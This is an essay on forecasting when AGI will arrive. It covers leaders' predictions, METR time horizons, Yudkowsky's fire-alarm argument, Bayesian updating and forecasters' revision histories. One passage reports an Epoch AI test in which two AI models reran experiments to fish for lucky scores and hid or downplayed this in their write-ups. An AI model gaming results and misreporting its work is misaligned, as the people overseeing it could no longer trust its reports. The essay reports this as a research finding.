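In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that people called him the boy who cried wolf. "There's a damn wolf this time," he said, "and you can drive it" (Fortune, 2025). He also said Tesla would start carrying paying passengers in Austin in June. This was more informative than another "next year" because it gave Tesla five months to prepare and made it easy for everyone else to tell if the forecast failed. Tesla did start the service there on 22 June. AP News' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025) put the fleet at 10 or 12 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat.

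Removing the monitors took much longer. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. Tesla's unsupervised driving rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) reported that by 19 November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers.

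Someone who had learned to ignore Musk was right to give his "next year" a likelihood ratio close to 1, but would have been wrong to treat his failures as evidence that driverless taxis were far away. Waymo, which relies on laser sensors and detailed maps, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, within the deadline Musk had set for Tesla. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Forecasters therefore had to specify whose driverless taxis they meant, where, and how many, because "next year" was correct in 2019 for a few suburbs of Phoenix but still wrong in 2026 for a million cars.

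### Do AI company leaders always give the same number of years?

Critics have accused the heads of AI companies of doing what Musk did, by always predicting that AGI is two or three years away. They usually cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The dated statements of three leaders give this accusation mixed support.

| Leader | Date | Statement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2011 | Human-level AGI, with a mean date of 2028 | About 17 years |
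| Shane Legg | October 2023 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | About 5 years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | 2–3 years |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | 1–2 years at the earliest |
| Dario Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 1–5 years |
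| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI could be as little as 1–2 years away | 1–2 years at the earliest |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 5½ years or more |

Legg is a clear counterexample. He kept the same date for twelve years, so the event he forecast got a year closer each year. Anyone will be able to check his forecast, though keeping the same date doesn't prove him right.

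The case against Amodei depends on whether his statements describe the same event. Critics compared his August 2023 forecast of "two or three years" with a similar-sounding one from February 2025. His defenders replied that holding a conversation like a well-educated person is much easier than doing original research, and AI did get good at conversation roughly on his schedule. One critic answered that "well-educated" and "highly intelligent" people sound much the same, and that Amodei had never explained the difference.

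Comparing the later statements with each other is fairer, since they all describe roughly the same powerful AI. Between October 2024 and January 2026, his earliest date moved from 2026 to about 2027, almost as fast as time passed. An earliest date has to move this way, because nobody can say in 2026 that something might arrive in 2025. A person whose median stayed at 2030 throughout could honestly have said "it could be as little as one or two years away" at each of these dates. His outer limit of 2030 is much more useful, because it will be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then.

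Altman's phrase "a few thousand days" could mean anything from five and a half years (two thousand days) to almost 25 (nine thousand), so he could repeat it for a long time without contradicting himself.

All three men work for companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is close, so they would probably make optimistic statements however near AGI was. They also see AI systems before release. A listener can allow for both facts by giving little weight to their general confidence and more to claims with a specific task and deadline.

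### Forecasting from benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, came with a forecast by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. One of its methods, called "benchmarks and gaps", is an argument for a near date that can get weaker as well as stronger. The forecaster estimates when AI systems will match the best people on a benchmark of research engineering tasks that a computer can score. She then lists the gaps between those tasks and the real job, such as longer projects, larger codebases and the lack of clear feedback, estimates how long each will take to close, and adds up the times.

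This method wouldn't have given a near date in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. The list of gaps between chess and most jobs would have included nearly everything, and nobody had seen any of those gaps closed. The method gets stronger as benchmarks start to resemble the work and forecasters can replace guesses about the gaps with measurements.

Suppose she expects AI to master a benchmark in one year and then to close three gaps, one after another, in a year each, so her forecast is four years. If the benchmark and the first gap both go as planned, she has two years left after two years. But if AI masters the benchmark on time and the first gap is still open a year later, she might double her estimate for each gap. She would then have five years left, one more than when she started.

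A run of excellent benchmark scores with no matching change in what companies can hand over to AI would weaken the argument most. It would also be weaker if the forecaster found a new gap for every one that closed, because her method would then always predict a few more years. She can guard against this by dating her list of gaps and counting later additions separately. By mid-2026 the evidence was mixed. Programmers were handing over whole projects, so some gaps in software had closed quickly, but AI systems were still struggling to run a café or a shop.

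Part of the 2025 forecast also had a feature that should worry anyone looking for distance-insensitive arguments. It allowed for a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, METR's "time horizon", in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected to this in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025). If the first doubling takes six months, then all the later ones, however many there are, fit into a fixed total:

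$$6 + 6(0.9) + 6(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - 0.9} = 60 \text{ months}.$$

Every threshold, no matter how high, is then less than five years away. A forecaster could have made the same assumption at almost any level of AI ability, whether AI could handle tasks of a second or a week, and got much the same answer. Progress may accelerate like this for a while, but the near date comes from the assumed 10%, which needs its own evidence.

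## Find evidence that would look different close to the event

Engine weights would have made a good indicator for flight if somebody in 1890 had written down how light an engine needed to be. A forecaster can still do this for an event that hasn't happened yet:

1. Define the event so that two people who disagree about its date could agree on whether it had happened.
2. Write down what the world should look like five years, two years and one year before it, with a threshold and a checking date for each observation.
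3. Estimate how probable each observation is at each of those distances, and how probable it is if the event is still decades off.
4. On the checking date, count what failed to appear as well as what appeared.

Suppose the event is AI that can do all of an AI company's research without human help. The probabilities here are invented.

| Observation | Event 5 years off | 2 years off | 1 year off | Decades off |
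|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a week | 50% | 85% | 95% | 20% |
| AI invents a training method as good as a recent human one it hasn't seen | 15% | 60% | 85% | 5% |
| A leading company lets AI choose most of its research directions | 2% | 25% | 70% | 1% |

If only the first of the three observations has appeared by the checking date, the forecaster multiplies the chance of seeing it by the chances of not seeing the other two. If the event is five years away, the result is 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.98, or 0.42. The result is 0.26 for two years, 0.04 for one year, and 0.19 for decades. Her evidence favours "five years" over "decades" by about two to one, and "decades" over "one year" by more than four to one. As with lists of required steps, the multiplication is sound only if the observations are independent of each other for any given distance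 to the event.

People tend to skip the last column. They ask whether a sign would appear just before the event, but not how often it would appear when the event is not near.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used METR's time horizon to judge whether progress had been very fast. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. Very fast progress in 2025 might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up only somewhat.

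In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. In November, METR's figure was 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, close to her January median. If she hadn't written down the range, it would be easy to remember 2026 as a year when AI far exceeded her forecast.

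### Smoke under the door

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would ever convince everybody that AGI was near. He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who sat alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real subjects, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

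Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while glancing at the others, and sees only calm faces. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But it solves this problem because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that AGI would produce smoke but no alarm, and that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable".

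Such evidence is hard to find partly because nobody has watched a thousand planets develop AI. If people had, they might know that a computer usually becomes Go champion ten years before AGI. With only one history, anyone can dismiss a computer's success at Go by saying the game was easier than it looked.

The date also depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts judge by what they know themselves. A commenter objected that this argument wasn't probabilistic enough, because seeing no sign of a secret AGI project is still weak evidence that there isn't one. The objection is right, and an outsider can weigh this evidence by estimating how likely she would be to hear of such a project if it existed.

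Yudkowsky also explained why a researcher can't infer much about how far away AGI is from how hard her work feels. He asked on Twitter how many years it took for the neural network community's best work to become a week's work for one graduate student. The most common answer was five. Companies pay their best engineers to do what a graduate student can't do in a week, so the engineers' work always feels hard. It will feel hard two years before AGI as well as thirty years before, and the tools used to build AGI won't be the ones they are struggling with today.

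Yudkowsky then listed what leading scientists had said would convince them that AGI was imminent. They would have to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or be impressed by machine abilities that still seemed magical to them. He thought none of these would happen until AGI had practically arrived.

His evidence that experts were guessing came from a survey of 352 machine learning researchers led by Katja Grace. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44 years, while those asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave 121. One commenter suggested a milder explanation, that the second group had first dated a series of increasingly difficult occupations and may have pushed each date later to stay consistent. Either way, an answer that changes by 77 years depending on how the question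 is asked can't be a precise estimate.

Yudkowsky therefore expected opinion to stay unsettled until AGI was very near. After many impressive papers, some sober people might say AGI was 15 years away, and later perhaps 10. Others would still object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation.

### The least impressive impossible feat

At a conference, probably in early 2017, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI.

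One prediction was that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. At the time, programs scored 50 or 60%, little better than a coin toss.

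Both answers held for two years. Language models passed 80% on Winograd schemas in 2019 and reached about 90% later that year, months after the deadline. The dishwasher took until January 2026, when the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading one by itself, though a company's demonstration is easier than doing the job every day in other people's kitchens. The panellists had sounded equally unsure about both feats, which came about seven years apart.

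Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should be able to name plenty of lesser feats that they can rule out for two years. He asked for the *least* impressive one, which is a little unfair. A sports scientist can be certain that nobody will run a marathon in an hour next year, yet not know the slowest time that is out of reach. It would be fairer to ask a sceptic for any three feats they would bet against at nine to one over the next two years, and then check the results. A sceptic who can't name three has little basis for being confident about ten years.

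The same question works on optimists if they name the most impressive feat that they are sure somebody *will* achieve within two years.

### When it is fair to discount a milestone

Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people expected such a win to require progress toward general intelligence. Deep Blue won with specialised methods that could do little besides play chess, so the win mainly showed that chess was easier than those people had supposed.

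Yudkowsky pointed out that this is likely to happen repeatedly. Nobody knows how much intelligence an impressive task needs, and the first ones machines do will tend to be those whose difficulty people have most overestimated. So it is often correct to discount a milestone after a machine reaches it.

A forecaster can avoid biasing the discount by distinguishing the ways of passing the milestone before anybody passes it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she gives AGI a 20% chance of being near and names a task that she thinks a machine may do by a certain date.

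| What happens by the date | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine does it with a method that works only for this task | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A machine does it with a general method | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| No machine does it | 10% | 70% | 3% |

If she hears only that a machine has succeeded, she should raise her estimate to 43%. If she then learns that the method was narrow, she should return to 20%, so she is right to say that the milestone meant little. But if the method is general, she should go up to 64%. Someone who discounts narrow successes but gives general ones no extra weight contradicts her own starting assumptions.

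Yudkowsky put DeepMind's Go program between the two. Its method didn't scale to AGI, but it looked like fairly general techniques applied to one game, and he concluded that such techniques would go further than he had thought.

People who discount a result because the task proved easy seldom go on to question their other estimates of difficulty. If chess turned out to be much easier than the experts supposed, their sense of how hard the remaining tasks are deserves less trust too. Saying "that only shows the task was easy" is fair about one task, but after ten tasks it becomes evidence that the speaker overestimates difficulty.

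### Does anyone need a fire alarm?

Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She accepted that groups get stuck in the way the smoke experiment shows, but doubted that an alarm is the usual way out. Alarms work for several reasons besides common knowledge, including that they give people an excuse to leave. People also respond to many dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds and some of them start to speak and act. She thought looking for ways to help a group get unstuck was more useful than asking whether a single undeniable event would get it moving.

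Commenters on the original essay added that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If so, governments or companies could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and practise their response to it. The milestone wouldn't have to be perfect, because people would be following a plan they had already agreed on. Another commenter proposed asking researchers what they would personally treat as an alarm, and how many years' warning they thought it would give.

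For forecasting, the bigger gap in Yudkowsky's essay is that it doesn't distinguish signs that everybody accepts from signs that are informative. A student alone in a smoky room can raise her estimate of a fire without anyone else's agreement. Similarly, an observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 should triple a forecaster's odds even if half her colleagues dispute it, provided her estimate already accounts for their reasons. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that nobody can reliably time such events more than a year or two ahead, would rule out using disputed signs this way, but the smoke experiment doesn't support that claim.

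### How opinion moved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 there was no agreement that AGI had arrived, but opinion had moved a long way. Governments began to treat advanced AI as dangerous in 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned of possible "catastrophic" harm but gave no date for AGI.

Views on timing changed more in 2026. In March Paul Christiano, by then a US government employee writing in a personal capacity, said that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends and that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". A few years earlier, a sceptic could have pointed to measurements that would have been more surprising if AGI were close than if it were far off. Christiano thought sceptics no longer had strong evidence of this kind.

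More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for an international effort to build tools for managing the pace of AI development. Wiblin reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had all said they wanted the world to be able to carry out a coordinated pause. In January 2026, full automation of AI research in 2027 would have shocked Wiblin, but by July he found it imaginable.

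Interest also spread beyond the industry. Coast FM, a regional British news site, reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that each update of METR's graph caused excitement and unease.

Opinion therefore went further than the sober people Yudkowsky imagined, who dared to say only 15 or 10 years. He was right that people would still be able to dispute the signs. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw all of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's conclusion that capabilities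 were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz wrote that the report had moved many people toward shorter timelines, so they updated on ambiguous evidence without waiting for a clear signal.

The prediction that opinion will stay unsettled until just before AGI arrives can't be proven wrong before then. The claim that the signs are still arguable would also be as true in 2017 as a year before AGI. Yudkowsky reasonably used it to argue against waiting for agreement, but it isn't evidence that AGI is close.

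### METR's time horizons

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and times those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length describes the difficulty of a task, and that the agent is typically several times faster than the person.

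The horizon changes a great deal with time, which is the main thing an indicator needs to do. Choosing a threshold is harder. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* cites an earlier suggestion by METR that substantially automating AI research might require a horizon of tens of hours. Public models have now reached that range, and people still run the research. This is consistent with METR's suggestion, which was that such a horizon might be necessary, not that it would be sufficient. But it shows why anyone who sets a threshold should also say what they expect to happen once it is reached.

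The length of a time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, though, that error changes the date of reaching any given length by only about four months.

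Models near the top of the scale are especially hard to measure. In June METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated some of the runs. The trade publication R&D World reported that discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An indicator can stop working just when people most want to read it, so a forecaster should also write down what she will use instead if that happens.

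Equal multiples of task length aren't equal increases in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth was easier to achieve than the graph suggests.

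The horizon's largest omission is ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) added that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over.

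METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

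*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, a factor of 33 would be a lag of only five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that AI improves more slowly on real work and the gap is widening. If that holds, the benchmark horizon could keep rising for years without AGI getting much closer.

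A forecaster has to guess the likelihood ratio. They might put the probability that public models would have reached 27 hours by now at 95% if AGI is within five years and 50% if it is further off, since models could improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones. The ratio is then 1.9, which would raise a forecast of 20% to 32%. Someone who agrees with Naam might put the second probability at 70%, which would raise the forecast only to 25%.

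### Can a model invent a training method?

Epoch AI's test measures something closer to what AI research needs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models had to invent a new way of training AI, starting from a strong existing method. The test compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide when to stop.

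GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training and seems to be copied from earlier work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company would have to check every result from a researcher that did this.

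This failure is much stronger evidence about the next year than about the next five. If AI that could do all of an AI company's research were less than a year away, the best public models would probably do better, so suppose the chance of a failure like this would be 20% in that case and 94% otherwise. A forecast of 5% within one year then falls to about 1%. Over five years, models have plenty of time to improve, so the chance of failure now might be 70% if the event is within five years and 95% if it isn't. The ratio of those two chances, 0.74, would bring the five-year forecast of 32% back down to about 26%, if we treat the two measurements as independent and this event as close enough to AGI.

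The test covers one invention and two models, and leaves out anything companies keep private. It also becomes less useful once models have trained on the paper, as newer ones probably had. GPT-6 Astra, the best of these, partly rebuilt the human method without mentioning it, and still didn't match the original. That result is some evidence of how well a model can carry out a known idea, but not of whether it can come up with a new one, so Epoch AI needs a new invention for each generation of models. Owen and Bye say that recent models already score far better than those of a year earlier would have. A useful indicator to list would be a model matching an unseen human method on three different problems, with an honest write-up.

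Another candidate is OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text, specifically the company's own code, before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This measure is harder to game than a benchmark score, and such an acceleration would be surprising if progress were running out. But the data come from 13 models at one company, and nobody has shown what level of error would mean AGI. Until someone does, the acceleration can justify a higher hazard rate but not a specific date.

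### Preparing with no sign to wait for

A forecaster may find no observation that is much more likely near the event than far from it. She is then in the same position as the die roller, whose rolls all look the same until the last one.

Suppose the median wait is 20 years at a constant hazard rate, and getting ready takes five. If she starts now, there is a 16% chance that the event comes before she is ready. If she starts in ten years, the chance is 41%. She can't wait to start until the event is five years away, because she won't be able to tell when that is.

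Constant hazard also makes "later" hard to justify, because a good reason to put off preparing will be just as good next year. To see what could make waiting worthwhile, let $h$ be the yearly hazard, $B$ the benefit of being ready, $c$ the cost of preparing now and $c'$ the cost next year. For simplicity, assume that preparing is quick and pays off whenever the event comes. Starting now is worth $B - c$. Waiting a year is worth $(1-h)(B - c')$, since with probability $h$ the event comes first and the benefit is lost. Starting now is better when

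$$hB > c - (1-h)c'.$$

If the cost stays the same, this reduces to $B > c$, so anything worth preparing for is worth preparing for now. If waiting a year makes preparation 20% cheaper and $h$ is 3.4%, the benefit has to be more than about 6.7 times the current cost to justify preparing now.

The best argument for delay is therefore that the work will take less effort later. This has some force in AI, because safety work on one kind of system may be useless for the next. Yudkowsky doubted that most people who say "later" have calculated this. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky thought anyone who wanted to wait should have a schedule of what to start and when. He asked people who planned to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six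 months on the best plan they could currently make, and to publish it even if it was bad.

She has to pay every year for preparation that decays, such as a trained emergency team, and each year it is worth at most $h$ times the benefit. That is 3.4% of the benefit if the median is 20 years, and 0.07% if it is 1,000 years. The lack of a warning sign never raises the hazard rate, so it can't justify preparing for every undated catastrophe that somebody can describe. She still needs a prior for how likely the event is, and some reason to think the preparation would help.

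## Check whether a forecaster's dates move as they should

A forecaster who watches indicators will keep revising her forecast, and other people can learn something from the revisions years before anyone knows who was right. Probability theory requires a careful forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects it to rise or fall on average, she should already have changed it. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

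The derivation takes one line. Let $H$ be "AGI arrives by 2035" and $E$ some result that she will learn next year. Either $E$ happens or it doesn't, so

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Suppose her probability is 20% now. She thinks next year's models have a 60% chance of passing some test, which would raise it to 28%. A failure must then lower it to 8%, because 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 8 = 20. If she says a failure would leave it at 20%, her expected forecast for next year is about 25%. She should either say 25% today or admit that a pass would move her less than she thought.

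An argument that sounds equally convincing at any distance from the event is the limiting case. If she is certain to hear next year that nobody knows how to build AGI, then $P(E) = 1$ and the equation reduces to $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$, so hearing it can't change the probability she gives $H$.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches try to seem virtuous. Someone reasons the same way if they treat every disappointing AI model as a sign that progress has stalled and every impressive one as a sign of hype. So does an enthusiast who explains each disappointment by saying companies are hiding their best work. Listeners rarely notice because they hear only half the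 reasoning at a time.

### Why a date can slip every year

A forecaster's date can keep slipping without any violation, as with the 20-sided die. With the same constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of the event within ten years is 40%. After five years without the event, the chance that it happens before the original deadline is 23%, because only five years remain, and the median date has moved five years later.

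The forecaster could have predicted at the start that her probability would most likely fall. There was a 77% chance of five quiet years, which would lower it to 23%, and a 23% chance that the event would come first, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average of the two is 40%, her starting probability. In any single year, her median date has a 95% chance of moving a year later. A critic who bets on that will nearly always win, but winning doesn't show that she made a mistake.

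The speed at which the date slips is more revealing. Under a constant hazard, the median date moves one year later for each year without the event. Under Lindy's law it moves two years later, because the estimated remaining wait also grows by a year. A forecaster whose date slips by more than two years per year should be able to name some bad news. If her date stays still as years pass without the event, she should be able to name some good news or a reason to expect the hazard to rise.

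### How much a probability should move

You can also test the size of the changes. Suppose someone's probability that a party will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then to 44%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to judge such a sequence without knowing anything about the election. It measures uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes.

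If $p$ is today's probability and $q$ is tomorrow's, conservation of expected evidence makes the average of $q$ equal to $p$. It follows that

$$E[(q-p)^2] = E[q^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[q(1-q)].$$

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who changes her forecast a lot should, on average, be becoming more certain. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement from her first forecast to the outcome equals her initial uncertainty.

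Take a forecaster who says 5% and never changes it until the question resolves. If the event doesn't happen, she moves from 5% to zero, a movement of 0.0025. If it does, she moves from 5% to 100%, a movement of 0.9025. If 5% was right, the expected movement is

$$0.95 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 \times 0.9025 = 0.0475,$$

exactly her initial uncertainty of 0.05 × 0.95. Sitting still is therefore consistent with perfect reasoning, and one motionless forecast proves nothing. Two hundred of them could. About ten of the events should happen, for a total movement of 9.5. If twenty happen, the total is 18.5, and she was wrong to sit at 5%.

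Too much movement can in principle show up in a single forecast, but only if it is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a forecast. They prove that someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.07 in total. Dropping from 50% to 20% and climbing back adds 0.18, so a forecaster would have to make that round trip twelve times to exceed the threshold.

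The test also has to use probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that almost any sequence of *expected values* could be likely for somebody who updates correctly, because expected values have no fixed scale, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. So a list of someone's AGI dates can't show that she revises her forecast too much, though a list of her probabilities for "AGI by 2030" might.

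The test has been applied to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so the habit seems to last. A baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning, which an algorithm updates after every play, moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, but only about 1% once the smallest trades were removed.

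Forecasts that move too much are hard to spot by checking calibration, which is whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin imagine someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of news. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated because she interprets each piece correctly, but they swing back and forth forever. A forecaster who follows the mood of her field could resemble her.

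### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeated their survey of AI researchers. Each time, they asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The table gives the median year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of this.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
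|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

For six years the date for tasks stayed the same, so the predicted wait got shorter. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Those releases were real evidence, but some of it was predictable. GPT-3 had been out for two years by the time of the 2022 survey, and a researcher who expected its successors to be much better should already have moved their date part of the way.

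The table is weak evidence about how well anyone updates. Different people answer each time, so the median can change without any researcher changing their mind. The two wordings gave medians 77 years apart in 2016 and 69 years apart in 2023, so the wording affected the answer more than seven years of news did.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, co-wrote *AI 2027* and have kept a much better record of their forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past median dates for AGI, mostly with reasons. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

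| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland thinks it was probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Their own forecasting models |
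| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |

Of the reasons Lifland gives for moving his dates, the one for mid-2024 looks most like mood. He writes that he has forgotten exactly why he moved, and that the people he was spending time with were at least part of it. Hardly any forecasters would admit this. Other people's opinions can be good evidence, but only if those people know something he hadn't already taken into account.

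Lifland's dates also moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. He had started by discounting the views of people in AI safety, because he thought the people who join the field are those who already expect AGI soon. The run suggests that he discounted their views too heavily and corrected the error a little at a time. Since then his dates have moved in both directions.

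Newspapers made the change during 2025 look larger than it was. AI Futures Project objected that several articles compared the old forecast's *most likely* year, 2027, with a median from the new one. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, which is still far more than the passage of time explains.

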